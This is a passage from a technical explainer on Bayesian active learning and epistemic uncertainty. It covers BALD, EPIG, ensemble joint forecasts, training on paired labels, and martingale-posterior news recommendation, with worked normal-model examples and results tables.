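Houlsby and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. Choosing by the entropy of the forecast did poorly, and so did query by committee, because neither rule separates noise from disagreement. On eight real classification datasets, BALD needed the fewest labels on average to reach 97.5% of the performance that labeling the full pool would give, but the entropy rule matched it on many of the datasets. Houlsby and colleagues conclude that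 those datasets contain little noise.

### Dividing fifty labels between two groups

Suppose the clinic uses the normal model to estimate the average recovery time in two groups of patients, with each patient's recovery time as a numerical label. The steady group has v = 0.9 and w = 0.1, and the erratic group has v = 0.1 and w = 0.9. The forecast variance, v + w, is 1 in both groups. However, one label reduces the belief variance by v²/(v + w), which is 0.81 in the steady group and 0.01 in the erratic group. The BALD score, ½ log₂(1 + v/w), is 1.66 bits in the steady group and 0.08 bits in the erratic group.

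Uncertainty sampling first labels one patient from each group. The forecast variance is then 0.19 in the steady group and 0.99 in the erratic group, where it cannot fall below 0.9. Every later label therefore goes to the erratic group. The table shows how different rules would divide 50 labels and the resulting sum of the two belief variances.

| Rule for choosing the next label | Steady group | Erratic group | Remaining belief variance |
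|---|---|---|---|
| Largest forecast variance, v + w | 1 | 49 | 0.106 |
| Largest belief variance, v | 6 | 44 | 0.033 |
| Largest BALD score | 29 | 21 | 0.033 |
| Equal split | 25 | 25 | 0.030 |
| Largest cut in belief variance | 15 | 35 | 0.027 |

Uncertainty sampling leaves almost four times as much belief variance as the best rule. It would do even worse if the noise variance in the erratic group were 1 instead of 0.9, because the forecast variance in that group would always be above 1 and the steady group would get no labels.

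Noisy examples are still worth labelling. The best rule gives the erratic group 35 of the 50 labels, because its average takes more observations to estimate accurately. The next label's value depends on how much it will reduce the uncertainty about a group's average, and after a few labels in the steady group, another one there reduces it very little.

An equal split also beats two rules based on epistemic uncertainty. Ranking by v gives the erratic group too many labels because it doesn't account for how little a noisy label reduces that uncertainty. BALD gives the steady group too many because it measures proportional reductions in uncertainty, so halving a variance of 0.02 counts as much as halving one of 0.2.

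### The experiment with clustered noise

Mittal and colleagues tested how much the choice between one-step and multi-step inference matters on data they generated in 100 separate clusters of inputs. Within a cluster, the underlying values were highly correlated, so one label helped predict the rest of the cluster, but it helped little with other clusters. Noise was high in some clusters and low in others. They trained a small transformer on many such datasets to forecast labels.

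To choose each label by multi-step inference, the learner did the following for every candidate:

1. Simulate a label for the candidate, add it to the data, and simulate another label for the same candidate, until there are 20.
2. Average the 20 simulated labels.
3. Repeat the first two steps to get 20 such averages, and calculate their variance.

The learner then asked for the true label of the candidate with the largest variance. In the one-step version, each path had only one simulated label.

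Each run lasted 50 queries, and the results are averages over 50,000 runs. Multi-step inference matched the predictive performance of one-step inference with nearly 10 times fewer labels.

The difference follows from the normal model, in which the averages have variance v + w/J, as with simulated rewards. With J = 1, this variance is 1 for both groups above, but with J = 20 it is 0.905 for the steady group and 0.145 for the erratic one. The multi-step rule thus comes close to ranking candidates by v. The ranking is inexact because a variance calculated from only 20 averages has a standard error of about a third of its size. The rule also takes a lot of computation, since it needs 400 simulated labels per candidate for every query.

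Mittal and colleagues compared only the two versions of uncertainty sampling, so their experiment doesn't show that simulating long paths is the best way to choose labels. They mention BALD but didn't test it. Both BALD and the covariance between two simulated labels, which equals v, would also have distinguished the noisy clusters from the unfamiliar ones. The experiment was also designed with very unequal noise, which makes one-step forecasts especially misleading.

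### When the noise is the same everywhere

If w is the same for every example, adding it to v does not change the order of the examples. The example with the largest forecast variance also has the largest v, the largest BALD score and the largest cut in its own belief variance, because all of these grow with v when w is fixed. In this case, uncertainty sampling needs only the variance of the one-step forecast, and the learner doesn't need to know w.

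Houlsby and colleagues trace this condition to maximum entropy sampling, which Sebastiani and Wynn proposed in 2000 for numerical labels with equal noise. Equal noise makes the expected entropy given θ the same for every example, so the rule can omit that term from the BALD formula.

Small differences in noise don't always matter. If the first of two examples has the larger belief variance, the forecast variances put them in the right order as long as

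v₁ − v₂ > w₂ − w₁

Suppose one example has v = 0.5 and w = 0.3, and another has v = 0.2 and w = 0.5. Their forecast variances are 0.8 and 0.7, so ranking by forecast variance puts them in the right order. If the second example's noise variance w rises to 0.7, its forecast variance becomes 0.9 and the order is wrong.

For yes/no labels, the condition holds if every example has a definite answer and the labels contain no errors. It also holds if the labeller makes mistakes at the same rate on every example. With a 5% error rate, the expected entropy given θ is 0.29 bits for every example, so ranking examples by the entropy of the forecast gives the same order as BALD. The condition fails when some examples are more ambiguous than others, as with the X-rays that may or may not call for a cast.

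### Information that does not improve the predictions

BALD measures information about the parameters, but most users want good predictions. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, argue that a label can be very informative about the parameters and useless for the predictions that matter. For example, a clinic for adults might have a few newborns in its database. Because the model has learned so little about newborns, testing them would provide a lot of information about its parameters but wouldn't improve its predictions for adults.

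Labels that give a lot of information about a curve can give almost none about the part a learner wants to predict. Suppose the learner wants to predict a smooth random curve at points between 0 and 1. The curve's value at each point has variance 1, values at points a distance d apart have covariance exp(−d²), and the labels have noise variance 1. The learner takes M labels, at the points M, 2M and so on up to M². With M = 10, the labels are far enough apart that each gives about half a bit of information about the curve, or 5 bits in total. But the covariance between the curve's values at 1 and at the nearest label, 10, is exp(−81), or about 10⁻³⁵. As M grows, the information about the whole curve goes to infinity, while the information about its values between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

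A larger pool of unlabelled examples can make the problem worse, because it contains more unusual examples for BALD to pick. In an experiment with two classes, two-dimensional inputs and a pool of 100,000 examples, BALD did far worse than choosing at random. The pool and the test examples came from the same distribution, so a mismatch between them did not cause the failure.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. It scores an example by how much its label is expected to reveal about the label of another input, x\*, drawn at random from the inputs that the user wants to predict:

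EPIG(x) = average over x\* of I(Y; Y\* | x, x\*)

This is the mutual information between two labels, so it requires a joint forecast of both.

In the normal model, the mutual information between two labels is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. A newborn with v = 0.9 and w = 0.1 has a BALD score of 1.66 bits, but an EPIG of zero if the newborn's label is uncorrelated with the target patient's. An adult with v = 0.5 and w = 0.5 has a BALD score of only 0.5 bits, but an EPIG of 0.13 bits if the correlation with the target is 0.4. The two scores therefore rank the patients in opposite orders. Equal noise would not remove this disagreement, because neither forecast variance nor BALD depends on how an example relates to the target.

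For classification, EPIG takes more computation than BALD because the learner must repeat the calculation for a sample of targets. It also requires some idea of which inputs matter. Without a sample of those inputs, the learner can draw targets from the unlabelled pool.

Bickford Smith and colleagues compared the rules on three standard datasets (telescope readings, satellite images and speech), with a limit of 300 labels. EPIG beat or matched BALD in every case. On images of handwritten digits, EPIG beat both BALD and random choice. Its lead over BALD was widest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG kept its advantage when it drew its targets from that pool.

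### Errors that cost more than others

EPIG suits a user who wants accurate probabilities for every target. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth, 2026) generalises it to other aims. The user first specifies a loss, which measures how bad each possible error is. The learner then picks the example whose label is expected to most reduce the loss of the best later prediction. This rule is EPIG when the loss is the logarithmic score. With squared error, it picks the example whose label is expected to most reduce the variance of the targets' forecasts. The rule that did best with fifty labels was of this kind, since the table measured success by variance.

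In one test, Huang and colleagues fitted a curve for each rule, using 3 initial labels and 25 more that the rule chose. They measured the ordinary squared error and a weighted version that gives errors more weight where the curve is high.

| How the learner chose labels | Squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.92 | 343 |
| To reduce squared error | 0.34 | 107 |
| To reduce weighted squared error | 1.59 | 72 |

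Each rule did best on the loss it targeted. The rule for the weighted loss did worse than random choice on ordinary squared error, because it concentrated its labels where the curve was high. On three real datasets about concrete, yachts and house prices, the rule that matched the loss also always did better than the one that did not. These rules look only one query ahead, so they share the limits of the knowledge gradient.

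*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compares several measures of epistemic uncertainty for classification when the aim is to get as many labels right as possible. The best measure counts only disagreement about which label is most likely. Other measures also count disagreement about the exact probabilities, even when every plausible model would predict the same label.

### Simple rules on real data

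Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, conjectured that epistemic uncertainty predicts which labels will be useful better than aleatoric uncertainty does, and their experiments were promising. Some later results agree. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reports that BALD chose better labels than the entropy of the forecast, even though the entropy often better estimated how far the model's uncertainty would eventually fall. It suggests that BALD is useful because it tracks what the model will learn in the short run, which is what matters when only a few labels can be collected.

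Other comparisons show little or no advantage. In one set of results in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), final accuracy was 61.9% for random choice, 62.8% for BALD and 63.4% for both margin and least-confidence sampling. *Bayesian Active Learning By Distribution Disagreement* (2025) tests rules modelled on BALD on four datasets with numerical labels. One rule did well with one type of model, but with another it did slightly worse than Coreset, a method that spreads its labels across the range of inputs.

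The large benchmark in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, November 2026) is even less favourable to epistemic uncertainty. It started with 1,000 labelled examples chosen at random and added 1,000 in each round. On two tabular datasets, no method beat an ordinary neural network with margin sampling, and most did not beat the same network with examples chosen at random. Choosing by total uncertainty consistently worked better than choosing by epistemic uncertainty alone. The strongest methods only adjusted the network's probabilities to match observed frequencies, so they had no measure of epistemic uncertainty.

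On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, groups of networks that averaged their forecasts clearly beat the single network, mostly because they predicted better rather than because they chose better examples to label. Even when their examples were chosen at random, the groups matched the single network with margin sampling. Total uncertainty again did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty, but the gap was smaller than on one of the other datasets, perhaps because few of the photographs are ambiguous.

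Rules that score each example separately may also do worse when many examples are chosen at once. In the steady group, the belief variance starts at 0.9, and labelling any one patient is expected to cut it by 0.81. The scores of ten such patients add up to 8.1, but labelling all ten cuts the variance by only 0.89. A learner that takes the top scorers can therefore fill a whole batch with near-duplicates.

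*Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) reports such results for batches made up of the highest-scoring examples. Across ten settings, results ranged from 77% to 83% with BALD and from 85% to 89% with EPIG. A method that builds each batch with EPIG while accounting for the labels already in it averaged 1 to 8 percentage points above random choice on eleven tabular, text and image datasets, although some of the smaller gains were within the margin of error.

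Hofman and colleagues offer two explanations for the success of total uncertainty in their benchmark. Aleatoric uncertainty may be high near the boundaries between classes, where labels also help locate the boundary. The estimates of epistemic uncertainty may also be poor, and a rule that ranks examples by a poor estimate can do worse than one that uses the forecast alone.

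## Neural networks that forecast equally well and decide differently

An ordinary neural network gives one forecast for each input and has no posterior to draw from. Researchers have devised many ways to approximate a posterior and have mostly compared these methods by their one-step forecasts. Osband and colleagues built the Neural Testbed to score joint forecasts as well. Several methods had nearly the same one-step scores but very different joint scores, and those with better joint scores also made better decisions.

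### The Neural Testbed

Each problem in the testbed starts with a randomly generated neural network, which takes the place of θ. An input is a pair of random numbers, and the random network gives the probability that the input's label is 1 rather than 0. The testbed draws training labels from these probabilities, trains each method on the labelled inputs and scores its forecasts for new inputs. Training sets range from 1 to 1,000 examples, and three settings control how noisy the labels are.

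The loss is the average of

log [probability of the labels under the random network / probability under the method's forecast]

A lower loss is better, but even exact Bayesian inference would have a positive loss, because the comparison is with a forecaster who already knows the random network. The testbed calculates the loss for one label at a time and for ten labels jointly, at ten random inputs. To make a joint forecast, it draws 1,000 networks from the method's approximate posterior, multiplies the probabilities of the ten labels within each network, and averages the products. If the method produces only a single network, there is no averaging, so the joint forecast treats the labels as independent.

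| Method | Source of the different networks | Loss, one label | Loss, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | None | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | Training from several random starting points | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | Switching off random units of one network | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | A separate normal distribution for each weight | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | A learned function from random numbers to weights | 0.130 | 1.107 |
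| Ensemble with prior functions | An ensemble with a fixed random network added to each member | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | Snapshots from training with added noise | 0.122 | 0.947 |

No method forecast one label significantly better than the single network. For ten labels, however, the losses ranged from 0.947 to 1.375. Ordinary ensembles and dropout, two of the most popular methods, did no better than the single network. Stochastic-gradient MCMC had a loss 0.42 nats lower than the single network's, which means it typically gave the ten labels a probability about 1.5 times as high.

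With unlimited computation, stochastic-gradient MCMC would sample from the exact posterior. In the testbed it ran for 500,000 training steps, discarded the first 100,000 and saved a network every 1,000 steps after that. This took orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods.

Osband and colleagues also varied the size and type of the random networks that generated the data. The joint scores still ranked the methods similarly. The one-step scores were less stable, and scores from very different networks were sometimes negatively correlated.

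### How prior functions keep an ensemble diverse

The members of an ordinary ensemble all fit the same data and often give similar forecasts even where there are no data. A prior function is a random network that stays fixed during training. Each member adds its own prior function to a trainable network, and training adjusts the trainable network until the sum fits the data. Near the training examples, the trainable networks compensate for the differences between the prior functions and the members agree, but far from the examples those differences remain and the members disagree.

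The normal model shows why this can approximate a posterior. Suppose that the shopkeeper makes many copies of the estimate for the new courier. For each copy, the shopkeeper draws a value θ₀ from the initial belief, adds simulated noise e with variance w to the real observation y, and picks the θ that minimises

(y + e − θ)²/w + (θ − θ₀)²/v

The solution is θ = [wθ₀ + v(y + e)]/(v + w). Across the copies, its variance is

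(w²v + v²w)/(v + w)² = vw/(v + w)

which is exactly the variance of the posterior. With v = 16 and w = 4, a 35-minute delivery gives copies with mean 34 and variance 3.2, as Bayes' rule does. If every copy used θ₀ = 30 and no simulated noise, all of them would give 34 and the shopkeeper would seem certain. In a neural network, a penalty on large weights in the trainable part takes the place of the second term, and random reweighting of the training examples can take the place of the noise.

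Disagreement between ensemble members changes the joint forecast even when it doesn't change the one-step forecast. For two similar inputs far from the training data, if every member gives each label a 50% chance of being 1, the probability that both are 1 is 0.25. If half of the members give each label a 90% chance and the other half give each a 10% chance, the average forecast for each label is still 50%, but the probability that both are 1 is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41.

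In the testbed, prior functions helped most when there were few training examples. Osband and colleagues drew them from the same process that generated the data, which gave the functions an advantage they would rarely have in practice.

### A bandit problem with 1,000 arms

To test the methods on decisions, Osband and colleagues turned the random networks into bandit problems. Each of the 1,000 arms had a list of 50 random numbers, which a random network converted into the arm's probability of giving a reward of 1. Trying one arm therefore gave information about similar arms. The player used Thompson sampling, drawing networks from the approximate posterior of the method being tested. Each game lasted 50,000 rounds. They left out stochastic-gradient MCMC because it took too much computation.

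Total regret correlated strongly with a method's ten-label loss in the testbed, but not significantly with its one-label loss. The testbed problems had only two numbers per input, but the ten-label loss predicted regret on much larger problems. The pattern was the same in games with 40 arms in two dimensions and 200 arms in ten dimensions.

The correlation is based on only six methods, which fall into two groups. The hypermodel and the ensemble with prior functions had ten-label losses of about 1.0 to 1.1, while the other four had losses of about 1.35 to 1.38. If joint scores were unrelated to regret, the two methods with the best joint scores would have the two lowest regrets by chance one time in 15. Repeating the experiment with new random numbers makes each method's results more precise but doesn't add methods. The two successful methods also both use random prior functions, so the correlation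 alone cannot show which of their shared features reduced regret.

The lack of correlation between one-step loss and regret is also only weak evidence that one-step forecast quality is unimportant, because the six losses barely varied, ranging from 0.128 to 0.130. The experiment does show that methods can make about equally good one-step forecasts and still differ greatly in regret.

Theory gives a reason to expect this. In the regret bound of Wen and colleagues, the reward lost to forecast errors is at most √(2ε), where ε is the forecast error. They prove that this limit holds for any choice whose reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the jointly forecast outcomes. In the testbed, the single network's ε is at least 0.42 nats, because exact inference would do at least as well as MCMC on average. The limit is therefore at least 0.92, which allows a large loss but does not imply one.

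### Whether joint scores add information

In *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020) had argued against using joint scores of this kind. In their experiments with numerical labels, a model's joint score depended almost entirely on its one-step scores. They also pointed out that randomly chosen inputs are usually far apart, so their labels have almost no correlation for a joint forecast to capture.

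In the normal model, ignoring the dependence between two labels raises the log loss by 0.83 nats when their correlation is 0.9, but by only 0.005 nats when it is 0.1. Forecasting twice the correct variance adds about 0.1 nats per label, so for weakly related inputs, ordinary errors in the one-step forecasts easily hide errors in the correlations.

Wang and colleagues proposed a score that removes the influence of the one-step forecasts. It replaces each model's means and variances with those of a reference model, keeps the model's own correlations, and scores the resulting joint forecast. It also uses groups of five inputs that are highly correlated under the reference model. Each model serves as the reference in turn, so the choice does not favour any of them.

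They tested how much correlations matter by using active learning on artificial data, where the true correlations are known. When a learner chose labels for their information about particular test points, models with more accurate correlations chose better labels (correlation coefficient 0.76). The accuracy of the model's variances made no visible difference when the learner chose labels for their information about the parameters, as BALD does.

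On eight real datasets, ordinary ensembles ranked close to the top under the new score. Their average rank was 1.91 on a scale from 0 (best) to 6 (worst), compared with 1.82 for the best method, a more computationally demanding form of MCMC. Bayes by Backprop averaged 4.36 and dropout 4.73, even though dropout had good one-step scores. The testbed results match these for Bayes by Backprop and dropout but not for ensembles. The two comparisons differ in the kind of label, the score and the way the networks represent noise, so it remains unclear how good ensembles are in general.

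The testbed partly answers the objection, since its joint scores did distinguish methods with equal one-step scores. But its inputs have only two dimensions, so ten random inputs often include some that are close together. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, found that the objection holds in higher dimensions. With 100-dimensional inputs, scores for ten random inputs no longer distinguished the methods.

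They explain the failure with a bag of coins, each with its own unknown chance of heads and a uniform prior. If the bag holds 1,000 coins and a forecaster predicts ten tosses, each of a randomly chosen coin, there is less than a 5% chance that any coin is drawn more than once. A forecaster who wrongly treats all tosses as independent therefore loses only about 0.0025 nats on average, even though they could never learn which coin is best.

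The remedy is to choose two inputs at random and fill all ten places by picking from those two. With the coins, the same mistake now adds about 0.77 nats to the loss, about 300 times as much as before. Repeating a single input would not be enough, because a forecaster who believed that all the coins shared one bias would predict repeated tosses of any one coin as well as possible but would be useless for choosing between coins.

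The method worked on a simple statistical model with a yes/no label. When each input had five or more numbers, an uninformed forecaster's loss was less than twice that of the best possible forecaster, even with 10,000 random inputs. With ten labels from two repeated inputs, it was at least twice as large. On the testbed with 100 numbers per input, the methods' rankings under the new score were much like those under the original score with two numbers per input, and prior functions again helped greatly. The more numbers per input, the larger the training sets on which prior functions still helped.

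Osband and colleagues tried ten real datasets, including credit records and small photographs. After tuning, no method had significantly better one-step scores than a single network, but the joint scores varied widely and correlated at 0.94 with those from the testbed. However, each input in these datasets has only one label, so repeating an input repeats its label. The test therefore treats every input like coin B, with an answer that is certain once seen, and would penalise a method for correctly predicting that an ambiguous photograph's label could vary between repeats.

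Both groups of researchers ended up scoring related inputs instead of random ones. They disagree mainly on whether to remove the effect of the one-step forecasts first.

### Why single labels cannot teach honest uncertainty

Some researchers train a network to state its epistemic uncertainty directly. For each input, the network outputs a whole distribution over θ, the chance that the label is 1. Training then needs a loss that compares this distribution with the label y. One proposal is to average the squared error over the distribution:

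E[(θ − y)²] = (E[θ] − y)² + Var(θ)

Uncertainty about θ adds to the loss whatever the label is, so the distribution with the lowest loss puts all its weight on a single value of θ. After seven heads in ten tosses of a coin, that value is 0.7, and the distribution is the same after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. Bengs and colleagues proved in 2022 that every convex loss averaged in this way, including the log score, is lowest when all the weight is on one value.

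Designers of these networks therefore add a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from a uniform distribution. This weight largely determines how uncertain the network appears. With squared error and one penalty for a whole series of n tosses, the best distribution is approximately normal with variance λ/(2n). The true posterior has variance of about θ(1 − θ)/n. The two match only when λ = 2θ(1 − θ), so choosing the right weight would require knowing θ. The right weight is 0.5 for a fair coin and 0.095 for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time.

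Simulations by Bengs and colleagues show the effect after 100,000 tosses. The table gives the entropy of the distribution over θ, which ranges from 0 (certain) to 9.97 (uniform). The last row adds the entropy of the exact posterior under a uniform prior.

| Penalty weight λ | Fair coin | Coin with 5% heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 2.73 | 2.71 |
| 10 | 4.87 | 4.85 |
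| Exact posterior | 2.71 | 1.51 |

For a given weight, the network would appear equally uncertain about both coins, although the same number of tosses determines the biased coin's θ more precisely. With the log score and one penalty of weight 1 for the whole series, minimising the loss gives the exact posterior, but the penalty is then a prior. Training usually adds the penalty once for every example, so its influence does not fade as data accumulate.

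Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) sought a general result for every loss that compares a distribution over θ with a single label. Their definitions imply that no such loss can make the honest answer strictly better than all others for both coin A and coin B. Someone who believes a distribution Q assigns probability E[θ] to a label of 1, so the expected loss of any answer depends on Q only through its mean. The beliefs about the two coins have the same mean, so each answer has the same expected loss under both.

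The theorems published by Bengs and colleagues cover two broad classes of loss, which they say are not exhaustive. One theorem is stated too strongly, because it rules out even losses under which honesty only ties for best, and the squared error of the mean forecast is such a loss. That loss still doesn't reward honesty about epistemic uncertainty, since it gives beliefs about coins A and B the same score. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and needs a prior.

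### Training on pairs of answers

The obstacle disappears when each input has two independent labels, because the probability of a pair depends on E[θ²] as well as E[θ]. Johnson and colleagues use this to train a network without specifying a prior:

1. Collect two independent answers to each question, for example from two people who label the same photograph.
2. Train the network to predict the first answer from the question, and the second answer from the question and the first answer.
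3. To check an answer later, calculate its probability twice, once from the question alone and once with the same answer already given as the first.

Seeing one answer helps the network forecast the other only if it doesn't already predict the right distribution of answers, and in that case training rewards it for using the first answer. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a student who copies only when they don't know the answer. The formula for two tosses of a coin converts the rise in probability between the two calculations into the epistemic variance.

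The guarantee holds if the network's forecasts of pairs are calibrated. The estimated variance V then equals the average squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. By Chebyshev's inequality, the difference exceeds √(V/β) in at most a fraction β of cases. For instance, if V is 0.0005, the forecast is within 10 percentage points of the true probability in at least 95% of cases.

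A similar result limits how often a network gives answers that the true process would never produce. Let C be the probability the network gives an answer from the question alone, divided by the probability it gives that answer after seeing the same answer once. If θ is the answer's true probability, C equals (E[θ])²/E[θ²], where E averages over the cases that the network cannot distinguish. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, θ is above zero in at least a fraction C of these cases, so the answer is impossible in at most 1 − C of them. For heads on coin B, C is 1/2, and half of such coins cannot land heads.

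Networks are never perfectly calibrated, but a separate set of paired answers can correct for this when the answers are yes or no. If the forecast is p and the true probability is θ, then

E[(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p)] = (θ − p)²

because the two answers are independent. With one answer, the corresponding average, E[(y − p)²], is (θ − p)² + θ(1 − θ), which mixes the forecast's error with the noise. Comparing the products with the network's own variance estimates shows how much to widen its error margins. Johnson and colleagues prove that the widened margins are valid with high probability over new inputs, whatever the network.

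The method was tested on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. A harder version added classes and scrambled the middle of each picture. The table compares the estimated epistemic variance with the actual squared error, both summed over the classes.

| Training method | Estimate | Actual error | Estimate, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
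|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, Gaussian-process output layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Single labels, Gaussian-process output layer | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Direct prediction of a distribution over θ | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

Training on pairs gave by far the most accurate estimates, with little or no loss of forecast accuracy. The ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014 in the harder version, although its actual error almost tripled. The eight networks made similar mistakes, so their agreement was misleading. Directly predicting a distribution over θ did badly, as Bengs and colleagues' work would suggest. Some networks trained on pairs still overfitted the small dataset and gave negative variances, which Johnson and colleagues discouraged with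 a small penalty.

In another test, a language model answered questions about the digits of π. The training answers were true statements about a digit, such as that it is even or how it is spelled, in varied wording. An answer could therefore have a low probability just because many other answers were also correct. The rate of false answers was generally slightly below the limit of 1 − C. Filtering answers by how far C was from 1 left no more false answers than filtering by probability or by agreement among several answers, and often left fewer. But C was sometimes above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and occasionally above 10,000 for garbled answers.

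### Numerical answers

In 2025, *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* adapted the method to numerical answers. The network predicts a mean and a variance for the first answer. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, the user draws many answers from this forecast, feeds each back as the first answer, and records the mean the network then predicts for the second. If the network is calibrated on pairs of answers, the covariance between the drawn answers and these means is the epistemic variance.

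Copying a single answer to make a pair does not work. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its whole variance, so the network would treat all the noise as epistemic uncertainty. In an experiment with artificial data, a network trained on copied answers gave high estimates of epistemic uncertainty where the data were noisiest, while one trained on real pairs gave high estimates only outside the range of the training data.

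In a wind-tunnel experiment, a network was trained on the forces on a wing at four wind speeds from 7.3 to 14.1 metres per second, then tested at 4.7. The average estimate of epistemic uncertainty was 13 times as high at the new speed, although it varied greatly between training runs. For drone noise, the estimate rose by 139% on two-bladed propellers when the network had trained only on propellers with three to five blades. It rose by only 49% on three-bladed propellers when the network had trained on those with two, four and five. The network's predictions were also less accurate for the two-bladed propellers.

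The guarantee does not cover conditions outside the training data, where the network may not be calibrated. It also requires the pairs to be independent. In the drone study, each pair came from splitting one recording in half. If a badly placed microphone affected a whole recording, both halves would contain the same error, and the method would count that error as epistemic uncertainty.

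## News recommendation by filling in missing outcomes

A news site publishes ten new articles in the morning. It shows each arriving reader one article and records whether they click. At first the site has only the headlines of the new articles, so it has to learn which ones readers like while choosing what to show. It also has records of how readers responded to thousands of older articles. Cai and colleagues use such records to train a network that forecasts the next response to an article from its headline and the responses so far. The site then chooses articles by simulating responses, much like the player in the two-arm experiment. Unlike in that experiment, the forecasts start from text, and a theorem limits the regret even when they are imperfect.

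### Uncertainty as missing responses

The usual Bayesian account places the uncertainty in each article's unknown click rate, θ. Cai and colleagues instead place it in the responses the site has not seen. If the site expected 10,000 readers and knew how each would respond to each article, it could pick the article with the most clicks and would have nothing left to learn. It therefore needs a distribution over the missing responses, which doesn't have to involve θ.

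This view has a long history. De Finetti thought that probability statements should concern only things people can observe. In 1984 Philip Dawid argued that forecasting is the main task of statistics and recommended building models from a sequence of one-step forecasts. Donald Rubin treated causal questions as missing-data problems. For example, when a patient takes a drug, nobody sees how the patient would have fared without it. Similarly, when a site shows a reader one of ten articles, nobody sees how that reader would have responded to the other nine.

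In *Martingale posterior distributions*, Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) turned these ideas into a general method. A statistician starts with a rule for forecasting the next observation, simulates a long future by adding each simulated observation to the data, and calculates the quantity of interest from the completed data. Repeating this many times gives a distribution for that quantity, called the martingale posterior. If the forecasts come from an ordinary Bayesian model, this procedure is multi-step inference, and Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem implies that it gives the usual posterior.

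Fong and colleagues illustrate this with ten observations in the normal model. They repeatedly simulate 1,000 further observations, and the distribution of the final estimates closely matches the exact posterior, which has mean 1.84 and variance 1/11.

The forecasts need not come from a prior, but they must form a martingale, meaning that the forecast after one more simulated observation must equal the current forecast on average. If a 50% forecast of a click rose to 70% after a simulated click and stayed at 50% otherwise, its average after one simulated response would be 60%. The simulation would then make the article look better without any new data.

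The martingale condition ensures that the simulated forecasts converge, but it doesn't make them sensible. For example, a rule that always moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards the latest response satisfies the condition, yet its simulated forecasts always converge to 0 or 1, as if every article were like coin B.

The simplest useful rule draws the next response at random from those already in the data, then adds it to the data. If 3 of an article's first 10 readers clicked, the first simulated reader clicks with probability 3/10. If that reader clicks, the next one clicks with probability 4/11. As more readers are simulated, the share of clicks settles at a random value with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.14. This is the Bayesian bootstrap, which Rubin proposed in 1981. *Moment Martingale Posteriors for Semiparametric Predictive Bayes* (2025) notes that its results are erratic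 in small samples. After a single click, for example, it predicts that every later reader will click. Before the first response it has nothing to draw from, so a site with new articles needs a better source of early forecasts.

*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) applies the predictive view to neural networks that forecast sequences. Cai and colleagues fix the number of readers at T and define the quantity of interest as an article's average response over those readers, so they don't need a theorem about infinite sequences. If the forecasts are correct, the chain rule of probability guarantees that the simulated responses have the right joint distribution.

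### Completing the table by hand

The responses form a table with a row for each article and a column for each reader. Before each choice, the site simulates responses one after another, as in the two-arm experiment, but it continues until every empty cell in each row is filled instead of stopping at a fixed number. It then averages the real and simulated responses in each row and shows the reader the article with the highest average.

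Suppose there are two articles and four readers. Reader 1 saw article A and clicked, and reader 2 saw article B and did not. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the forecast probability of a click is (clicks + 1)/(responses + 2), the rule for a coin with a uniform prior.

For article A, the first forecast is 2/3. The first simulated response happens to be 0 (no click), which lowers the forecast to 1/2. The second is 1, which raises it to 3/5, and the third is 0. For article B, the first forecast is 1/3. All three simulated responses happen to be 1, and the first two raise the forecast to 1/2 and then 3/5.

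| Article | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Reader 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (real) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | 1 | 0 (real) | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

The site therefore shows article B to reader 3, although A has the better record. Across all possible completions, B has the higher average with probability 5%, and the two tie with probability 10%. If the site breaks ties with a coin toss, it shows B only 10% of the time.

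If its forecasts are correct, the site shows each article with exactly the probability that the article would have the best average over all T readers. Thompson sampling means choosing each option with the probability that it is best, so the site does Thompson sampling without ever drawing a click rate. If it had simulated only one response per article, it would have shown B 33% of the time, because a single response is noisy.

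### Learning from past articles

Cai and colleagues train the network on the headline and a sequence of responses for each past article. The loss is the sum of −log(probability given to the actual response) over the whole sequence. The network predicts the first response from the headline alone, and the five-hundredth from the headline and the 499 earlier responses. To predict well throughout the sequence, it must learn what a headline suggests and how quickly to revise that initial prediction.

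One of their networks makes this explicit. It turns the headline into two positive numbers, α and β, and forecasts a click with probability

(α + clicks)/(α + β + responses)

The ratio of α to β determines the first forecast, and the larger the two numbers are, the less each response changes the forecast. The network learns how large to make them from the later responses in each sequence.

A second, more flexible network takes the headline, the share of clicks and the number of responses, and can learn other ways of combining them. Neither network needs more training once the new articles are out. The site adds each response to the input instead.

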